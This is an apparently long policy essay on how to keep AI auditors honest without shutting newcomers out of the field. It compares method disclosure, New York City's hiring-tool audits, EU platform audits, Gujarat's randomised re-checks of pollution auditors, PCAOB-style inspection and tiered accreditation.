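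Evaluators can publish a test's purpose, size and grading rules while keeping the questions private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness about a test's purpose and the users it is meant to represent, because a test that represents ordinary users may reveal little about skilled attackers. Governments haven't agreed on what evaluators should share, and the question remained open at a meeting described by the UK AI Security Institute.

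### Who reads the report, and what can they tell?

Most readers of evaluation reports are other evaluators. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to do more than skim the reports. A rejected job applicant is even less likely to read a technical appendix. Langenbucher expects people to take an AI certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the auditor examined only one question, such as bias.

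Disclosure can work even if most people never read the report, because one competent critic can warn thousands of others. Checking a report also takes much less work than redoing the audit. If auditors published 500 reports a year and a specialist needed two days to check each one, the checking would take 1,000 days, or about five people working full time.

Somebody still has to employ those five people. *Frontier Lag* suggests that academic journals could require authors to disclose the most important facts about the tested model and ask peer reviewers to check that these facts support the conclusions. Commercial audits don't go through a journal. Rival auditors can read them and have a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate what they find.

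Expert readers can catch a mistake in an audit's logic. For example, Davis and colleagues could see from the documents themselves that some claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the accuracy of the model inside it. Such an audit of a medical tool could show that its diagnoses are accurate but miss that doctors misread its warnings.

Carelessness and fraud are much harder to detect. In the invented disclosure, Northgate might have run the test three times and published only the lowest score, or a fault in the test network might have made ten tasks impossible. The disclosure would look the same either way. A reader with the full logs could find the network fault, but not a run that Northgate had deleted.

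McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass official emissions tests. The test procedure was public, but reading it would not have revealed the cheating, which was in the cars' software. Researchers uncovered the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Repeating a test, or running a different one, can expose problems that reading the procedure can't.

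Whether publishing the method lets outsiders check an audit therefore depends mainly on their access to the system. Anyone can submit new applications to a public hiring tool, but almost nobody can repeat a test of an unreleased model, however well the evaluator describes it.

An auditor may not lose business even if a reader finds a serious fault in its method. Langenbucher notes that for many kinds of auditor, people in the market can't reliably see failures. Publishing methods could even help a company that wants an easy audit find the auditor who tests the least.

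### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required employers to publish audit results since July 2023, but does not require auditors to have a credential. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The law disqualifies auditors who helped develop the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. As of May 2026, Langenbucher considered it the only American law in force that explicitly required an outside audit.

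A reader needs no expertise to understand the published figures. The main one is the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio.

The figures can still hide discrimination because the city allows audits that pool data from several employers. Suppose five employers of equal size use the same tool and each passes 40 per cent of men. Four of them also pass 40 per cent of women, but the fifth passes only 20 per cent. The pooled pass rate for women is 36 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.90, while the ratio at the fifth employer is 0.50. Readers can see the problem only in a breakdown by employer, which the summary doesn't have to include.

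In practice, outsiders could find few published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law also requires. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, which is the uncertainty the title refers to.

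Employers have a reason to read the law narrowly. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation, while a published ratio of 0.60 could be useful evidence in a discrimination suit against them. The published results may therefore be better than average, even if every auditor is honest.

Enforcement has done little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters didn't reach the right place.

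New York therefore tests the first premise well but the others poorly. It shows that a duty to publish achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and officials seldom check. Licensing auditors wouldn't have fixed that, because most of the missing audits were ones that employers had to post on their own websites.

### Platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more disclosure. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act, including their duties to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content. The audits therefore cover much more than AI. Auditors must be independent and have proven expertise, but they don't need to be on an approved list.

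The platforms choose the auditors, and large professional firms have done most of the work. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia, so the lack of a compulsory credential left some room for a newer firm.

Platforms must publish the audit report and their response to its recommendations within three months of receiving the report, though they may remove confidential information. The reports give a conclusion for each duty and describe the procedures used to reach it, and some are hundreds of pages long. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

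Critics found that publication didn't settle what counts as compliance. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks effectively but sets no measure of effectiveness. Auditors often had to use definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied, so a report could show that a platform followed its own procedure without showing that the procedure protected anyone. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, presumably among those readers cared about most.

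Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024, before the first reports, that traditional audit firms could turn ambitious ideas about testing algorithms into standardised paperwork. The reliance on platforms' own benchmarks suggests they had a point, though the Act's vagueness is at least as much to blame as the auditors.

Critics could complain about borrowed benchmarks only because the reports disclosed them, and the Commission can use the same reports to decide where to investigate. But outsiders could not check most of the conclusions because they lacked the internal documents that the auditors had seen.

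### Is company transparency the same thing?

A prominent paper seems to contradict NTIA. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage (2026) and many co-authors argue that outsiders scrutinise AI less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that transparency alone can't close the gap. They want auditors to examine AI developers.

The two claims are about different kinds of transparency. Brundage and colleagues discuss what AI companies publish about themselves, while NTIA discussed what auditors publish about their work. If a developer published its safety policy, readers would still need an auditor to find out whether staff follow it. They would then need a way to tell whether the audit was any good, which is the problem NTIA was addressing. One can therefore believe both that company transparency is no substitute for an audit and that method transparency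 is the best check on auditors.

If a developer can't safely publish how it protects its model from theft, an auditor can't publish the details of how it tested that protection. Readers would learn what the auditor covered and concluded, but would have to take the testing itself on trust. Confidential access is the main reason for having an audit, but the more an audit depends on it, the less its published method can prove.

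### Langenbucher's two layers

To avoid the confidentiality problem, Langenbucher proposes that auditors publish their general testing standards and methods. For each client, they would publish only a compact certificate or score explaining what they tested, without revealing how the company met the requirements.

An auditor of the interview-scoring tool, for example, would explain on its website how it measures pass rates, which groups it compares and how much data it needs. The certificate would state that the tool passed a test for sex and race bias, and give the month it passed. The public would learn what the certificate covered, other developers could prepare for the test, and rival auditors could criticise and improve the method.

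This would be much better than a certificate with no explanation, and it might have exposed the narrow scope of HireVue's audit. But it would miss most of the problems in the Northgate report. The safety filters, the five days of access and the developer's two changes were specific to one job, so a general description of Northgate's methods wouldn't include them, and a short certificate could easily omit them. The proposal would be stronger if every certificate had to state the access, time and payment for that audit, and any departures from the usual method. These facts wouldn't normally reveal a trade secret.

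Langenbucher wants auditors to publish their methods, but doesn't offer this as a replacement for credentials or expect readers to do all the checking. The proposal also includes accreditation and independence rules for auditors, modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, and a structure inside the client company for dealing with the auditor.

### When is disclosure enough?

Disclosure can replace a credential for most uninvited audits. "Gender Shades," Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of programs that guess a person's gender from a photo, described its test set and method. The three companies it audited could run the same comparison themselves, so an exam certificate would have added very little to the evidence. All three later released versions with lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

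Publishing the method can take the place of a credential for simple commercial audits with public inputs and an agreed measure. If a vendor publishes pass rates for each group and employer, a statistician can check the arithmetic, and a reporter can send in test applications to see whether the tool behaves as described. Requiring a licence for these audits would reduce the supply of auditors for little gain in quality.

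A published report on a frontier model audit can show readers that the scope was narrow, the access was short or the conclusion went beyond the evidence. A credential can give them some reason to trust the parts they can't see, such as the handling of dangerous material or the grading of private questions, but only if the issuer has examined the auditor's practical work. The two are more useful together, because an accreditor could read the full report when the public sees only a redacted version.

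Neither a published method nor a credential helps much when an employer doesn't publish the audit, a developer refuses access, or a regulator ignores a damaging report. They also wouldn't reliably expose an auditor who deletes an inconvenient result, unless someone else can rerun the test or inspect the original records.

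## Which designs check auditors without closing the field?

The best-supported way to keep auditors honest is to repeat a random sample of their tests and to stop clients from choosing and paying them. In an experiment in India, a package of such changes cut false reports by about 80 per cent without adding an entry requirement. Accreditation is still useful where outsiders can't repeat the tests, as with most frontier models. It shuts out fewer people if only an audit's leaders need it.

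### Gujarat's qualified but unreliable auditors

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditors already needed credentials. Each team had to have four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

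None of this made the audits reliable, because the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that 29 per cent of ordinary audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Plants paid roughly $500 per audit on average. For most plants, that was less than it cost to take the readings and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably inventing numbers.

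The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. For a randomly chosen half, four things changed. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency visited a random sample of plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and repeated the auditor's readings. Auditors knew each reading had a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy.

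Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, which brought the rate down from 29 per cent to about 6 per cent. The plants responded by polluting less, particularly the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. With the same degrees and certificates, they reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed group, where the incentives were different. Strict entry rules can therefore coexist with a great deal of false reporting. The result doesn't prove that the degrees were useless, since there were no auditors without them to compare.

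The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less improvement.

The package should not reduce the supply of auditors much. It excluded nobody who already held the credential, and a guaranteed fee above the market price ought to attract auditors. The older rules were more restrictive, since the cap of 15 plants per team meant that 473 plants needed at least 32 teams.

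Pollution is easier to re-check than most properties of an AI system. A second team could send the same test applications to a hiring tool two weeks later, but the vendor might have updated the tool by then. An AI version of the scheme would therefore need vendors to keep a working copy of the version the auditor tested.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Like the Gujarat scheme, the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 would assign auditors neutrally and pay them from a common fund. Besides accreditation, it would add direct government oversight of the auditing firms. That oversight should include repeat tests, to come closer to what worked in Gujarat.

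Random assignment works best when there are many suitable auditors. If twelve firms can audit a hiring tool, the vendor can't predict which one it will get and has little reason to court any of them. But if only two teams can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and one is busy, the clearinghouse can only assign the other. It could still help by paying that team, so that the team depends less on the developer's money.

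The design's main weakness is that a single body would decide who qualifies, who gets work and how much they earn, so an auditor who fell out with it would have nowhere else to go. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. The memo treats this as a reason for Congress to secure the agencies' role in overseeing private auditors, but the same risk is a reason to hesitate before giving one federal body so much control.

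A private fund would avoid some of that risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit administer pooled money, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need strong internal security and a track record in red-teaming. They would use approved methods that could change as the technology does.

The track record requirement is the part most likely to close the field, because a new laboratory might need funding to get the experience that the fund requires. The fund could set aside, say, a tenth of its budget for small trial contracts in which newcomers repeat part of an established assessor's work. The fund could then compare their results, and the newcomers would have a record.

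### Inspecting audits after the auditor has signed them

Another way to check auditors is to let them work first and inspect their work later. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse, does this for American company auditors. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms and samples of their audits, and can bring enforcement cases.

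*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would accredit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. A government would approve its standards, but the body would remain private so that it could offer higher pay than a government agency and change its rules faster.

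There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves company audits. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the law that created the PCAOB. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. Phillip Lamoreaux later compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection issued more of these warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

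Inspection therefore reduces supply too. It is better targeted than requiring an extra year of college, but not perfectly targeted. The 2002 law also changed many other rules, and a competent firm with two or three public clients may have left because compliance cost more than those clients paid.

An inspector also needs a budget and protection from politics, and the PCAOB has recently had trouble with both. In early 2026 the SEC, which oversees it, removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 10 per cent in the PCAOB's inspection budget, after several years of rapid growth. By mid-May the PCAOB hadn't published any inspection reports on Canadian firms that year (Ellis, *When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection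 report?*, 2026).

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defended the cuts as a check on excessive burdens and on the board's considerable power over audit firms. That concern is legitimate, and NTIA had the same one about AI credentials. But the cuts also reduced salaries, which matter a lot for an inspector that has to recruit from the industry it inspects. The PCAOB's chair had earned $672,676 a year, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). An AI inspector competing with frontier developers for staff might need to pay even more, and would find those salaries just as hard to justify to politicians.

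Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the AI body's board members. No single government could then replace most of the board in a week. But the governments would have to agree on standards, which could be slow in a field where methods change within months.

Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, which could let them inspect more audits. This is an efficient way to find honest mistakes, but it is less likely to catch an auditor who deliberately goes easy on a client, because inspectors would be relying on that auditor to flag the client as risky. An inspector of AI auditors could choose some audits this way and the rest at random.

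### Asking a second auditor to repeat the work

Inspecting the files may still miss a result that the auditor deleted. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with the same access could repeat the audit.

If a second auditor repeats one audit in five and has a 70 per cent chance of noticing leniency, the overall chance of detection is 14 per cent. If accreditation is worth $1 million, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from leniency is $140,000, which is more than the $100,000 of future work it protects.

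Repeat audits take up auditors' time, though. If a field that can do 500 audits a year repeated one in five in full, it could do only about 417 new audits. That 17 per cent loss is slightly larger than the fall in first-time candidates when American states made accountants study for an extra year. The Gujarat re-checks took much less work because the agency repeated only the readings. An AI scheme could likewise rerun a few important tests without repeating the interviews and paperwork.

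Re-checks also let a regulator punish a large audit firm that is too important to put out of business. The regulator can reduce the firm's fee for an inaccurate report, as the Gujarat scheme did.

Linking auditors' pay to accuracy needs care in AI, because there is often no known correct answer to check their work against. Two competent teams can run the same tests and disagree about whether a model is safe. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's conclusion. A regulator could safely link pay to whether reported scores can be reproduced, without considering the auditors' conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often auditors draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show how much disagreement is normal.

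### Accrediting some of the team

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes tiered accreditation. The first tier would cover basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality management, and governments could require it for some contracts.

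Letting people without accreditation fill limited roles, such as technical analysis, could allow more audits to run at once. If a field has 40 accredited people and each audit needs ten people, only four audits can run at once if everyone must be accredited. If only four of the ten must be, the same 40 people can lead ten audits, provided 60 other capable people are available to fill the remaining places.

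Many of those people could come from universities. Brundage and colleagues want extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, who often already have the technical skills and could use the income. But many will later apply for jobs at the developers they audited, so the scheme would need a waiting period that doesn't deter students.

Tiers could fail by giving people in the limited roles permanently lower standing. Accredited firms would decide which outsiders to hire, and might pass over a researcher who had criticised their methods. Tiers also don't protect uninvited audits. For those, the paper proposes a safe harbour for good-faith testers who follow best practices. Any dispute about whether they did so would be settled afterwards.

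The paper's many co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. Not every co-author endorses every proposal, and few other people know as much about the work. Still, the paper is right to recommend significant representation on the oversight body's board from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

Its most useful idea for protecting supply may be to have companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists pay for public estimates, at least quarterly, of how many audits the field can do and how good they are. An accreditor could then raise its requirements as capacity grows, and would have a warning before a new rule caused a shortage like the one the Pentagon was heading for.

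### Britain's slower approach

The UK government considered certifying people, certifying processes and accrediting firms, and decided in September 2025 to begin with people. It put off the other two because it thought the market was too immature. Assurance firms' services are so varied and customised that general accreditation requirements would be hard to write, and certifying processes would be similarly difficult for audits that combine several methods. The government also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body, and asked a consortium to do the preparatory work first.

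The consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, started in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its first-year tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics, setting out the skills needed for assurance work, and studying what information auditors need from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says that people will probably show they follow the code through a professional register. techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialty with a certificate.

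This sequence hardly reduces the supply of auditors, because it excludes nobody yet. The order also makes sense, since an exam written before the skills framework would be partly guesswork. But clients get little help in the meantime, and a register based on promises of good conduct could even mislead them if they took a name on the list as proof of skill.

The later stages could hurt small firms. Certifying a person should cost them less than certifying a process, but they find it particularly hard to attract and keep skilled staff, and large firms could outbid them for the first people to qualify. The consortium's core members include BSI, which sells algorithm audits, but no small assurance firm, so small firms will have to rely mainly on techUK's industry advisory group to represent them.

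### Who would bother to get certified?

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. Nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should issue it, and many proposed their own organisations.

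Some interviewees doubted that experienced auditors would apply, since those auditors already have plenty of clients. A certificate could then mark its holder as a beginner, the opposite of what it is meant to show. Letting established auditors qualify by submitting past work would help, provided examiners actually assess it.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, so that people can qualify in the work they do. A machine-learning engineer who works in a team with a lawyer, for example, shouldn't have to pass a law exam. Research for the UK roadmap supports separate tracks, finding that governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex systems.

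But every track needs its own exam. If writing and marking one costs $200,000 a year, 500 candidates can cover it at $400 each, while 20 candidates would have to pay $10,000 each. The specialties with the fewest experts, such as biosecurity, would have the highest exam fees. A public subsidy of a few million dollars could solve this, or an issuer could assess these experts individually instead of by exam.

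### Provisional credentials and expiry dates

A provisional credential lets people work before they have passed a full assessment. It suits a field in which nobody has had time to build a long record, but it depends on having enough examiners. If 200 people get one-year provisional credentials on the same day and examiners can assess ten a month, 80 people will still be waiting when their credentials run out. The issuer must then stop them from working or give them more time, as the EU did with medical devices. After one extension, people will reasonably expect another. Issuers can avoid this by counting their examiners first and staggering the dates.

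Provisional auditors also do real audits, and some of those will be bad. An issuer could limit the damage by restricting these auditors to lower-risk systems or by repeating more of their tests.

Expiry dates on credentials guard against outdated knowledge. British toxicologists on a professional register renew their registration every five years, but that would be too long for most AI specialties. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating increasingly autonomous systems are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

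Short expiry periods are expensive, however. An engineer who bills $200 an hour and needs 60 hours to prepare for an exam gives up $12,000 in billings each time. For someone who does five audits a year, that is $480 an audit with a five-year certificate and $2,400 with a one-year certificate. After the first exam, a ten-hour yearly update on new methods would cost $400 an audit and probably cover most of the changes.

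Requiring auditors to renew their credentials has little effect on honesty unless somebody checks their work. Gujarat's auditors had to recertify every two years and still filed false reports. A credential issuer would learn much more from repeating a few of each applicant's recent tests before renewal than from another written exam.

### Competing issuers and recognition across borders

Several issuers already run competing schemes for AI auditors, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and ISACA. IEEE, the engineering association, runs a programme for assessing the ethics of AI products and charges new lead assessors $999 a year. Competition helps applicants because they can go elsewhere if one issuer treats them badly.

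Having several issuers helps clients much less, because issuers can compete by making their certificates easier to earn. One interviewee in *Going pro?* said some certificates "just look nice". A single demanding issuer would solve that problem but bring back the danger of concentration.

A shared practical test might preserve most of the benefits of competition. A national accreditor could give a sample of each issuer's certified auditors the same system with ten planted faults, and publish the average number found by each issuer's auditors. If one issuer's auditors found eight and another's found three, clients could compare the issuers without knowing anything about AI. The accreditor would need a new system each time, or issuers would teach the faults.

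Auditors who work internationally would also benefit if countries recognized each other's certificates. Groves and colleagues suggest this because they consider requiring a separate certificate for every market impractical. The institutions for reciprocal recognition are at an early stage. Britain's accreditation service and the TIC Council, which represents testing and inspection companies, formed a consortium on AI quality, and the IAF, the international forum of accreditation bodies, has joined it.

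If countries fully recognise each other's credentials, auditors can qualify wherever the exam is easiest, and that exam can become the standard for every participating country. An auditor may also know one country's AI law but not another's. Countries could instead recognise each other's technical exams and add a short test on local law. If a full exam takes 60 hours of preparation and each local test takes five, an auditor working in ten countries would need 110 hours instead of 600. The countries would still have to agree on the technical exam, perhaps by using the planted-fault test to compare auditors from each country.

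### Which design fits which kind of audit?

A routine bias audit has public inputs and a standard measure, so it needs the lightest entry rules for auditors. The main problem in New York City has been the law's coverage, which *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. A city could let any independent auditor file a standard report and use the money it would have spent on auditor exams to repeat a random sample of the tests. It could also check which employers should have filed a report.

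For an enterprise product, such as a customer-service chatbot, cost is a bigger problem. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that custom evaluations are too expensive for many smaller companies, so the buyers who can least absorb a failure have the least evidence. Resaro sells assurance and recommends its own framework, but the problem is real, and requiring an accredited auditor for every product would make it worse. Voluntary certificates and reusable test plans would give cautious buyers something to rely on while leaving cheaper options open.

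Audits that require access to secret information about a frontier model justify the strictest rules, because few outsiders can check the work and a leak could be dangerous. Accreditation should cover the audit organisation's security and the people leading the audit, but unaccredited specialists should still be able to take part. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to use evaluators they don't own, govern or have other significant business with. A government institute could act as the second auditor, since it can handle secrets and doesn't need the developer's fees.

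Nobody appears to have tested any of these packages on AI auditors, so the matches below are judgements based on evidence from other fields.

| Setting | Who may audit | Check on finished work | Who chooses and pays | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bias audit | Any independent auditor who publishes the method | City or state repeats a random sample of tests | Client, with a small filing fee to fund the repeats | Employers decide that the law doesn't cover them |
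| Enterprise product | Anyone, with optional certificates from competing issuers | Accreditor tests a sample of certified auditors on planted faults | Client | Issuers lower their standards to attract applicants |
| Frontier model with secret access | Accredited organisation, with unaccredited specialists on its team | Government institute or second team repeats key tests with the same access | Neutral body, from a common fund | Too few capable teams for assignment to mean much |
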